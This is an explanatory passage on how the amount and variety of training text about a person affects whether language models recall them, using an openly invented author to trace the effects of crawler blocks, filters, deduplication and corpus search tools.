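The averages rise steadily, but individuals vary widely around them. Citations and the h-index, which combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them, together explained only about 35% of the variance. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, the share was about 22% for 603 researchers. Both figures may understate the link, because some citation counts in the first study belong to namesakes and the second study sampled only researchers above a minimum number of citations, which narrows the range.

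A researcher's field also matters. Models recognised programming-language researchers 44% of the time and computer architects 18%, although the architects had more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials, course notes and blog posts spread researchers' names more widely in some fields than in others, but didn't count these sources.

Being connected with a well-known tool or method seems to help a researcher be recognized more than citations do. Li reports recognition rates of at least 86% for researchers who were connected with a very popular software project or had their own Wikipedia page, compared with an average of 34% for those with neither at similar citation levels. Li's claim that this holds whatever the citation count goes too far, because no one with fewer than 500 citations had a rate above 75%, so the group with rates of at least 86% can't have included any of them. People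 who write popular software may also get more press coverage for other reasons.

A method usually becomes better known than its inventor. Among the 36 models in Li and Shi's study, 81% recognised ReAct, a method for getting models to alternate between reasoning and using tools, and 67% recognised the researcher who introduced it. For DPO, a post-training method, the figures were 92% and 61%. Many pages explain a method without naming its inventor, so a model can learn about the method from them without any increase in the inventor's exposure count.

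Medals on their own do little. Li and Shi's recognition rates for several groups were:

| Group | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 53% |
| Originators of named methods | 65% |
| Winners of Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes | above 95% |

Li and Shi conclude that a credential spreads a person's name only if some named work comes with it. The order fits that view, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the medallists, because the judge applied stricter rules to them than to researchers, and the researchers were sampled because they had published and been cited. Comparing medallists within one contest avoids both problems. At China's 2009 national informatics olympiad, the average recognition rate was 10% for gold medallists, 3% for silver and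 2% for bronze. Within each medal class, a higher score made no difference. Most of the few medallists whom many models recognised had become known for later work.

The timing of attention may matter too. Li and Shi tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and compared recognition of each event with daily views of its Wikipedia article. The height of the peak in views explained 34% of the variance, and how long the interest lasted added only 4.5 percentage points. They think this is because most articles about an event appear at its peak. That is plausible, but page views measure readership rather than the number of articles published, so the explanation remains untested. If it holds for people, a novelist who got a week of heavy coverage for winning a major prize could appear in more training text than one with a small, steady readership.

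### Varied wording and identical copies

Forty pages about Orrell could be forty separately written articles or forty copies of one press release. Both count as 40 exposures, but the separate articles should make a model more likely to recall her.

This happens because models learn to predict the next token. If *The Salt Ledger* always follows the same dozen words of a press release, the model can predict the title from those words without connecting it to Orrell. When the sentence changes from page to page, her name is one of the few clues that stay the same, so the model predicts the title better by linking it to her name. Answering a question that no page contains word for word requires that link.

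Researchers have tested how varied wording affects recall by using biographies of invented people, which let them control how many wordings each fact gets. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that more variety improved recall, and Zucchet and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to show that models learn facts in stages. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which discusses both studies, reproduced these effects on a much smaller scale. The researchers replaced the biographies with 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens, one for the subject and one for the answer, and placed them in ten kinds of artificial sentence. Each pair appeared in one to nine of these kinds during training. They then tested whether the model could complete a pair in the kinds of sentence where that pair had not appeared.

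Every model eventually completed the pairs perfectly in familiar kinds of sentence. Depending on how the sentences differed, models that had seen each pair in very few kinds of sentence could fail on unfamiliar kinds however long they trained. More variety prevented that failure but slowed learning, so a moderate amount worked best when training was short. The slower learning could matter for people with little coverage. If Orrell appears on only five pages, all worded differently, the model may not train on them often enough to benefit from the variety.

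The small model failed because training on repetitive text led it to a worse solution, not because it lacked room to store the pairs in a usable form. Behnia and colleagues trained one model on varied sentences. They then copied two of its layers, the one that converts tokens into numbers and the one that converts numbers back into tokens, to another model before training it on unvaried sentences. Copying both layers improved recall in unfamiliar sentences, but copying only one didn't.

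These results came from tiny models trained on meaningless tokens, so the numbers won't apply to biographies. But the pattern is one possible explanation for why a model can't recall some facts it has stored. After training on forty copies of the press release, model B might complete the release's sentences perfectly and still answer "unknown" when asked who Orrell is. Training seven times on one highly rated page about her probably improves recall less than training once on each of seven pages by different writers.

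## How crawling, filtering and deduplication change what a corpus holds about a person

Two developers can start from the same saved copies of the web and still train on very different amounts of text about Tamsin Orrell. Developers of closed models rarely describe the steps in between, but several groups have published their methods along with their corpora. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. Both groups took their pages from Common Crawl, so a reader can follow pages about the same person through both sets of rules.

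This example applies real rules to invented numbers for Orrell. Suppose she appears on 30 pages: twelve bookshop and festival pages that reprint her publisher's biography with small changes, ten newspaper reviews, six readers' blog posts and two pages on her own website. Common Crawl saves a new snapshot of the web several times a year. If all 30 pages were online for 40 snapshots, it could have made 1,200 captures of them (30 × 40).

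### Sites that block crawlers

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl obeys the file as it stands on the day of the crawl. If four of the reviews are in a newspaper that blocked Common Crawl before the last ten snapshots, the archive misses 4 × 10 = 40 captures and holds 1,160. It still has 30 captures of each of those four reviews from before the block.

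A developer can also apply sites' current crawler blocks to pages collected earlier. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model whose developers did this to FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. The English data lost more tokens than the rest, and sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot more often than any other crawler. Under this rule, all four reviews would disappear, leaving 1,040 captures.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how excluding sites that block AI crawlers affects a model. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, and the sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of each version. Across ten general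 benchmarks, the model trained on the full version averaged 42.5%, and the model trained on the filtered version averaged 42.8%. When they also removed another 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

General benchmarks contain few questions about little-known people, so a test on news articles is more relevant here. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the model trained without the blocked sites scored 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this gap as a loss of specific knowledge, but it is only 14 questions and could be due to chance. Both scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing if each question had four options.

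Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of documents with a long word sequence in common with New York Times pages only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues found many reprints on other sites in the remaining data, which probably explains part of why the reduction was so small. A block should therefore remove little of the text about someone with wide press coverage, but much more of the text about someone whom only one local newspaper has written about.

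A developer's inability to crawl a particular site, such as X or the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, might explain a gap between two models, but this is conjecture unless the developer's own documents or a published corpus confirm it. A block in robots.txt isn't confirmation, because the developer may have saved the pages earlier, bought a licence or collected reposts. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers.

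### Extracting the text and checking its language

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and advertisements, and a program called an extractor tries to keep only the main text. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus. A model trained on text from an extractor called Trafilatura did better than one trained on those files, so they used Trafilatura. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA compared Trafilatura with another extractor, jusText, on 13 snapshots and judged the text to be of about the same quality. After the same filters, however, jusText produced 1,380 billion tokens and Trafilatura 994 billion, and they chose jusText.

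The choice of extractor alone therefore changed the amount of text by 39%. People whose names appear in side panels, captions and lists probably lose the most, because extractors can misclassify these as menus. Suppose that Trafilatura misses Orrell's biography in a side panel on two bookshop pages, and jusText extracts it. Her count then falls from 1,160 to 1,080 under FineWeb's rules but stays at 1,160 under Nemotron-CC's.

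Both corpora keep only pages classified as English, using a language classifier called fastText that scores how likely each page is to be English, from 0 to 1. The minimum score is 0.65 for FineWeb and 0.3 for Nemotron-CC. One of Orrell's pages alternates between English and Polish and scores 0.5, so FineWeb drops its 40 captures and Nemotron-CC keeps them. This leaves 1,040 captures in FineWeb and 1,160 in Nemotron-CC.

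### Whose pages do the filters drop?

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured how such filters affect different kinds of people. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 Common Crawl snapshots. They used software to identify from these pages whether each site belonged to a person or an organisation, what the person did and where they were based. About 2.6 million sites belonged to individuals. They then ran ten language and quality filters on another randomly chosen page from each site.

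The language filters removed pages from Asia at the highest rates. One filter, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia at 2.4 times the rate for Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, as Orrell's does. Others were entirely in English but contained many names of people, products or places from elsewhere, which the filters misclassified as another language. Biographies are full of such names, so the filters may be more likely to remove a page in good English about a Korean engineer than a similar page about a British one.

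The effects of quality filters varied more by occupation. For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict policy that kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages and a mild one that removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. With a classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, the strict policy kept 35% of pages from people who called themselves laureates and 31% of those from composers. The mild policy removed 21% of wedding planners' pages and 20% of home inspectors' pages. With a classifier that imitates the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, the strict policy kept 34% of essayists' pages, and the mild policy removed 33% of home inspectors' pages.

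Simple filtering rules from Gopher, an older DeepMind model, removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers and 38% from illustrators, but only 16% from counsellors. The rules check things like length, repetition and common English words. Many designers' pages probably fail because they are mostly pictures.

A group's pages can score high on one filter and still be removed at a high rate by another. The Wikipedia-style classifier scored laureates' pages higher than those of any other occupation, but CLD2 removed 13% of laureates' pages, compared with 5.2% of pages overall. Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, while a real pipeline applies several in a row, so it could remove more of a person's pages, or different ones.

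The study also covers pages written by people, not pages about them. Orrell's reviews are on news sites, and three of the classifiers gave news and media sites their highest or nearly highest scores, so her reviews are probably at less risk of being filtered out than her own website. The opposite may be true of a tradesperson who has a website but no press coverage.

### How FineWeb and Nemotron-CC judge quality

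FineWeb filters pages mainly by their layout. Among other rules, it drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. In a test on one snapshot, these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens that remained after earlier steps. They are likely to remove staff directories, results tables and festival line-ups, which contain most of what the web holds about many athletes and lecturers.

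FineWeb-Edu is filtered much more strictly. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The share of text about education, history, culture and politics rose, and the share about business, film, theatre and travel fell. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would probably learn relatively more about historians and less about actors than one trained on FineWeb, although both corpora come from the same crawl.

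Su and colleagues found that the usual layout rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they apply these rules only to pages with low ratings. They also rate every page with three classifiers and use the highest rating, which gives an unusual page more chances to score highly. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer approach that also looks for pages similar to benchmark questions, which could favor people whose biographies resemble quiz material.

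Three of the bookshop pages with Orrell's biography consist mostly of short lines and would fail both corpora's layout rules. They stay in the count here because both pipelines remove duplicates before applying those rules.

### Removing personal data

Filters for personal data usually do not remove biographical details. Before releasing FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues masked email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Orrell's name, books and birthplace stay in the text, so her count does not change.

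However, removing one person's data can affect what a model reveals about someone else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, added real email addresses to Wikipedia text, each once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and looked for the addresses in its output. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and one trained on all of them revealed 283. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding other addresses to the training text increased how many of a given set the model revealed.

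The researchers also removed every address that a model had revealed and trained a new model from the same starting point. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. After four rounds of removal and retraining, the same prompts produced no more addresses.

Overlapping names seem to be part of the cause. In a separate experiment, 177 email addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text. When Borkar and colleagues removed the text containing the same names and repeated that training, only 10 of them became extractable. Email addresses follow patterns that birthplaces and book titles do not, and this was a small model in a late stage of training, so the result may not apply to biographies. Still, a model's recall of Orrell may depend on more than the text about her.

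### Finding near-copies

Deduplication changes Orrell's count far more than any of the filters. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that models memorise repeated text much more readily, and Kandpal and colleagues recommended removing copies to protect privacy. Exact copies are easy to find, but each bookshop has edited the biography a little, so the developer needs a way to recognise near-copies.

FineWeb breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages. A 200-word biography has 196 runs. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the original and the edited copy share 191 runs out of 201, and *s* = 0.95. Five scattered changes lower *s* to 171/221, or 0.77.

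Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. The software keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number exactly when the run with the smallest number across both pages appears on both. Each distinct run is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a match is *s*, the share of distinct runs that appear on both pages.

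FineWeb repeats the procedure with 112 hash functions and arranges the results in 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as copies if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With *b* bands of *r* hashes, one band agrees completely with probability *s*^*r* and fails to with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. All the bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the probability of a match is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

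For *s* = 0.75 and FineWeb's settings, *s*^*r* is about 0.10 and *P* is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%.

The settings matter a great deal. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports using 9,000 hashes in 20 buckets of 450, and calls its approach aggressive. The table compares that setting with FineWeb's, and with what RefinedWeb's would be if the two numbers were swapped:

| Similarity *s* | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 20 bands of 450 (RefinedWeb as printed) | 450 bands of 20 (numbers swapped) |
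|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 0% | 76% |
| 0.90 | almost 100% | 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 20% | almost 100% |

As printed, RefinedWeb's deduplication setting would miss most pairs of pages that are 99% alike, so it would not be aggressive. With its two numbers swapped, the setting behaves much like FineWeb's, so the paper probably printed them in the wrong order. An estimate of surviving copies based on the printed setting would be far too high.

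Even good deduplication settings can miss quotations. If a blogger puts the whole 200-word biography into a 400-word post, the two texts share 196 of 396 five-word runs. Their similarity is 0.49, and FineWeb would match them only about 5% of the time.

### One copy per crawl or one copy in all

FineWeb's deduplication compares pages only within the same snapshot. In each of the 40 snapshots, it reduces the ten bookshop pages that still contain Orrell's biography to one, which leaves 40 copies. Her reviews, blog posts and remaining web page have no near-copies within a snapshot, so all 640 of their captures remain, bringing the total to 680.

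Nemotron-CC looks for copies across all 99 of the snapshots it uses. If the pages never changed, each review, blog post and page of her own survives once, and so does the biography. That makes 10 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 19. (Both totals assume that the software finds every edited copy of the biography.)

The layout rules apply next. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of copies, and 3 of the 10 bookshop pages fail the rules. In about 12 of the 40 snapshots, the software will therefore keep a failing page, delete the good ones as duplicates and then delete the failing page too. On average, 28 copies of the biography survive, and the total falls to 668. With Nemotron-CC's rules, the same loss can happen only once, but it removes the biography altogether. The chance is one in four if each of the 12 pages is equally likely to be kept.

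Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and cut some of the oldest snapshots by 90%. To their surprise, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. They then trained one model on the text that remained from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. Text that stays on the web for years, or that many sites repeat, seems better on average than text that appears once. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models than removing them across all snapshots.

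*LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes another open model, similarly argues that the number of copies may be a sign of quality, because people repost articles they think are good. The number may also just reflect a template that thousands of sites use. The corpus therefore leaves out the copies but records how many there were, so users can restore the original proportions.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately therefore favours people whose pages have been online for a long time. Pages about a novelist who became known last year can't appear in all 40 snapshots. Separate deduplication also favours old facts. If Orrell moved from Leeds to Hull after 30 of the 40 snapshots, and every page was updated immediately, "Leeds" would still outnumber "Hull" by three to one.

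*Dolma* (2024) removes duplicates in three steps, first pages with the same address, then identical pages, then identical paragraphs. The first step removed 53.2% of the documents. The last removed 18.7% of the paragraphs left after the first step, including the author descriptions that a site repeats below each person's articles. If Orrell writes a newspaper column, a line such as "Tamsin Orrell is the author of *The Salt Ledger*" could survive below one column and be removed from all the others. The corpus would still contain her columns, but her name would appear with them much less often.

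*DataComp-LM* (2024) and *FLUX* remove repeated paragraphs and repeated pages together, using a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences already seen. FLUX shares one such record between two snapshots. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the developers of GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 all used MinHash. Readers can infer little from the method alone about how many copies a corpus contains. *DataComp-LM* deduplicated its main corpus in separate parts, so many near-copies remained. Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-copies across the whole corpus reduces it from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1 trillion.

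### Weighting and rewriting

A developer can also decide how often to use each source. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the highest-rated web pages and added academic papers and code, which adds mentions of researchers and programmers whose names rarely appear on ordinary web pages. Su and colleagues took 73% of the tokens in their standard experiments from the web and the rest from code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. The number of times a person is named in a web corpus can therefore be a poor guide to how often their name appears in training.

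Nemotron-CC goes further and has a model rewrite some pages. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo 12B, a model with 12 billion weights, to rewrite the lowest-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia and remove errors and clutter. For the highest-rated pages, the model produced five new versions: a passage in the style of Wikipedia, a set of questions and answers, a shorter text, an extract of the main facts and a list of those facts. From 451 billion tokens of highly rated text, it made about 1,540 billion new ones. The researchers lacked the time and computing power to rewrite pages with middling ratings.

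Suppose that four of Orrell's reviews are among the highest-rated pages, her biography is among the lowest-rated and everything else is in between. The reviews gain 4 × 5 = 20 new passages and the biography gains one. Her 19 documents become 40, or 38 if the biography was lost earlier:

| Stage | FineWeb's rules | Nemotron-CC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Captured by Common Crawl | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| After text extraction | 1,080 | 1,160 |
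| After the language filter | 1,040 | 1,160 |
| After deduplication | 680 | 19 |
| After the layout rules | 668 on average | 18 or 19 |
| After rewriting | 668 | 38 or 40 |

People on highly rated pages gain the most from rewriting, but not everyone on those pages does. Su and colleagues noticed that the model left out details when it rewrote long texts, so they cut pages into shorter segments. A short summary may still leave out someone the article mentions only once.

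The gap between 668 and 40 overstates the difference in exposure because the corpora differ in size. A developer who trains on 15 trillion tokens goes through FineWeb once but Nemotron-CC about 2.4 times. Orrell's exposure count would then be 668 with FineWeb and about 95 with Nemotron-CC, a factor of seven instead of seventeen.

### What the copies are worth

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns from a known number of copies. They generated biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthplace, university, occupation and email address. After removing any pages that matched the inserted text from a web corpus, they inserted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, at random. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on either 100 or 500 billion tokens.

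After training on 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the larger model could supply a missing detail with almost perfect accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the name. Accuracy also varied between details from the same biography. When the prompt gave a person's name and nationality, the models could pick most details from a list almost perfectly after many copies, but they picked the right occupation less than half the time. A model that gives Orrell's birthplace correctly but not her occupation may well have trained on both facts equally often.

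The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If that holds for much longer training, Orrell's 668 exposures in 15 trillion tokens are equivalent to four or five copies in 100 billion, and her 95 to less than one. Larger models need fewer copies, so the comparison underestimates what the biggest ones would recall. Still, it suggests that a difference in deduplication could determine whether a model recalls her.

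What a model retains also depends on when it sees a text during training. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than if they had been spread evenly. Developers often save their best text for the end. After the main stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion tokens that included their highest-quality pages. One review of Orrell's novel in that final selection could add more to what the model retains than several copies early on.

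Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies. After many repetitions, the larger model was better at answering questions that gave only a name when it had been trained on these versions than when it had been trained on exact copies. This fits the earlier finding that varied wording helps recall, and it suggests that Nemotron-CC's rewritten passages may help recall more than the same number of copies in FineWeb.

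### Which differences would show in the answers?

If a model doesn't recognise Orrell, its answers can't show which step, if any, removed her from the corpus. A blocked site, a missed side panel, a low English score, a bad quality rating and a single mention among trillions of tokens all lead to the same "unknown". Likewise, a page has the same exposure count whether the developer repeated it seven times or it survived from seven snapshots.

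Asking about many people can separate some of these causes. If two models do equally well on British novelists but one is much worse on Korean novelists who are just as prominent in English, the weaker model's developer may have used a stricter language filter. A gap between historians and actors would suggest a filter like FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If one model lacks only facts that a single newspaper reported, its developer may have respected that newspaper's block. These patterns aren't proof, because the first gap might also arise if one developer crawled fewer Korean sites, and the last if the other model's developer bought a licence for the newspaper.

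People whose details have changed allow a more specific test. A model trained on one copy per snapshot should be more likely to give Leeds as Orrell's current home than a model trained on one copy in total. An early knowledge cutoff would also make that answer more likely, so the investigator should also ask both models about people who first became known at the time of her move. If both models can identify those people but only one still gives Leeds as Orrell's home, the cutoff is a less likely explanation.

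Rewriting might leave the clearest trace. A model trained on many exact copies of the publisher's biography should be better at continuing its sentences, while one trained on many rewritten versions should be better at answering "Who is Tamsin Orrell?" Nobody has tested this on two commercial models. Post-training can teach a model not to reproduce long passages, so it is best to compare base models.

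## Checking answers against corpora that can be searched

A few developers publish the text they train on, so an investigator can look up how much of it concerns Tamsin Orrell rather than inferring this from a model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) released all 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia, an older model family, on a public corpus called the Pile. Software can count how often a name appears in a corpus of this size in a fraction of a second, but somebody still has to work out which person each occurrence refers to.

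### Counting a string in trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus from start to end for every question would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Take the five words "salt and sand and sea". The text starting at word 2 is "and sand and sea", and the text starting at word 4 is "and sea". Sorting all five positions gives 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. Both places where "and" occurs are now next to each other, and the same is true of any string in any corpus. The software finds the first and last entries that begin with the string, and

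count = last entry − first entry + 1

Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding one end takes about log₂ *N* comparisons in a corpus of *N* tokens, or about 42 for 4.6 trillion tokens. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

The same index can show which tokens follow a string:

*P*(next token | string) = count(string + next token) / count(string)

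If "Tamsin Orrell, a" occurs 40 times in the corpus and "bridge" comes next in 24 of them (60%), this quick check suggests that the corpus contains more about the engineer than about the novelist.

A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only every 32nd entry and reconstructing the others when needed. It indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. If Orrell is common in those snapshots but missing from a filtered corpus, the filters may have removed pages about her, or she may have become better known since the developer collected the corpus.

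Counts from different corpora are hard to compare unless the sizes of the corpora are known. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for a public search service, reports 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.39 trillion tokens. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* reports 3,202,538 in DCLM, the corpus that *DataComp-LM* describes. The total is higher in DCLM, but if infini-gram mini's index covers the 4.34 trillion tokens that infini-gram lists for DCLM's main corpus, the university appears only 0.74 times per million tokens there, compared with 1.70 in RedPajama.

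These tools find only exact strings. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also finds phrases with similar words, or with a word added or missing. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compares the lists. On its scale, where 1 means identical, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 against "gold medal". A search for "born in Leeds" could also find "raised in Leeds". Searching for names is riskier because different first names often have similar lists, so the search could return text about other people.

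### Matching an answer to the training text

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a name. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it on infini-gram for the Olmo models. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text and is not part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. From an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' tests, it keeps 23.
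3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, picking them at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies these steps to a short biography of the singer Celine Dion and lists several matches, including "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "performing at a young age and gained". Because the first match puts her surname next to her birthplace, at least one training document very probably states where she was born. The second match could come from a page about any performer.

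OLMoTrace is less helpful when the answer is wrong. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked for Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted were about him. The corpus almost certainly contains pages about him, because the model correctly connected him with his software project Datasette, but the answer didn't share enough distinctive wording with those pages for OLMoTrace to find them.

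Even a relevant match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a system meant to find more relevant documents. It uses a language model to suggest related terms, searches for combinations of them with infini-gram, and ranks the results by meaning. The paper tests the system on Olmo 2's answer to a question about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from helping traumatised people. One of OLMoTrace's matches for that answer was from a text about nicotine and caffeine, which shared only a list of symptoms with it. InfiniSearch retrieved an average of 179 documents for each claim, and when OLMoTrace's documents were added to them, the best ranked about 85th. This was one question,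 and InfiniSearch's own software did the ranking, but the result supports Willison's complaint. In a search about a person, the related terms might include "author" and "writer" as well as "novelist".

### From a name to a fact

Suppose an investigator compares the base versions of two open models of similar size, Olmo 2 13B and Pythia-12B. The infini-gram service has indexes for the training data of both, with 4.61 trillion tokens for Olmo 2 and 383 billion for the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. In June 2026 it had no index for Olmo 3. Orrell is invented, so the counts and answers below are too.

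The investigator counts the full name, then counts it together with words that identify each woman. In the query "Tamsin Orrell AND novel OR novelist OR author", the service applies OR before AND, so it looks for the name near any of the three words. "Near" means within 100 tokens unless the investigator changes the limit. Adding the title of the novel, or the words "footbridge" and "Hull", gives a count for each fact:

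| Search (invented counts) | Olmo 2 13B's data | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| "Tamsin Orrell" | 640 | 45 |
| Name near "novel", "novelist" or "author" | 210 | 4 |
| Name near "bridge" or "engineer" | 330 | 38 |
| Name near "The Salt Ledger" | 160 | 2 |
| Name near "footbridge" and "Hull" | 120 | 30 |

Identifying words miss some passages and misplace others, such as a review that praises the novelist's description of a bridge. The investigator therefore reads a random sample of 50 of the 640 occurrences in Olmo 2's data and finds that 18, or 36%, refer to the novelist. The 95% interval for her share is

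0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50) = 0.36 ± 0.13

so between about 145 and 315 occurrences are hers. The Pile has few enough to read all of them, and 4 of the 45 refer to her.

Next, the investigator gives each model the opening "The novelist Tamsin Orrell is best known for her book" ten times. Olmo 2 continues with *The Salt Ledger* nine times and Pythia never does. Olmo 2 names Hull eight times and Pythia six times when given a similar opening about the engineer's footbridge.

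Olmo 2's data links Orrell to the novel 80 times as often as the Pile does. Its corpus is also about twelve times as large, and *Hubble* found that what a model retains depends on how frequent a text is relative to the corpus. Per trillion tokens, Olmo 2's data makes the link about 35 times and the Pile about 5 times. Olmo 2's data has both the higher total and the higher frequency, so a difference in training data is a good explanation for the answers about the novel. For the footbridge, Olmo 2's data has four times the total but Pythia's has three times the frequency, so it isn't surprising that both models do fairly well. Pythia's success there also makes it less likely that the model simply can't recall obscure people.

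If the Pile had linked Orrell to the novel 150 times, the investigator would have had to drop the idea that Pythia's developers collected too little about her and look for a cause in the model or the prompt.

### Mentions that a string search misses

A newspaper profile may use Orrell's full name once and then call her "Orrell", "she" or "the author". A search for her full name would find only that one mention, even if the profile goes on to give many facts about her. LMEnt, a copy of English Wikipedia labelled by Gottesman and colleagues, avoids this problem because it can be searched for a person instead of a string. It labels mentions of each person, place or thing with its number in the database Wikidata, and it finds those mentions in three ways. Links added by Wikipedia's editors identify some of them. A program identifies more by comparing the surrounding words with descriptions of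 the candidates. Another program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills" and "the team", and the whole group gets the number of its named members.

Links found about 115 million mentions, the comparison program 203 million, and grouping 310 million. Many of these overlap, so the total is about 400 million. Links and the comparison program together found at most 318 million, so at least 82 million, a fifth of the total, came only from grouping. Many of these are probably pronouns and descriptions that a search for names would miss.

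Adding nicknames and other variants to a string search does not solve the problem. Gottesman and colleagues had a language model judge passages retrieved for 1,000 Wikipedia subjects. As they retrieved more passages, the share that were about the subject stayed at 97% or more for LMEnt, but fell to 84% for an exact search on the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included other names. For Orrell, "T. M. Orrell" would be a sensible addition, but "Orrell" alone would bring in passages about everyone with that surname.

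LMEnt covers only 3.6 billion tokens, and labelling them took five days on eight powerful graphics processors. At the same speed, labelling Olmo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would take the same processors more than 17 years. For most corpora, searching for a string and reading a sample of the results is still the practical choice.

String searches also have smaller gaps. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues note that a word can be tokenized differently after a quotation mark than after a space, so a search may miss it. If either part of an AND query occurs more than 50,000 times, the service estimates the count from a random subset of documents. For a rare name and a common word, the estimate can be zero even though the two appear together. Raising the limit, to as much as 500,000, or reading the passages that contain the name reduces this risk.

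### When the published text is not quite the training text

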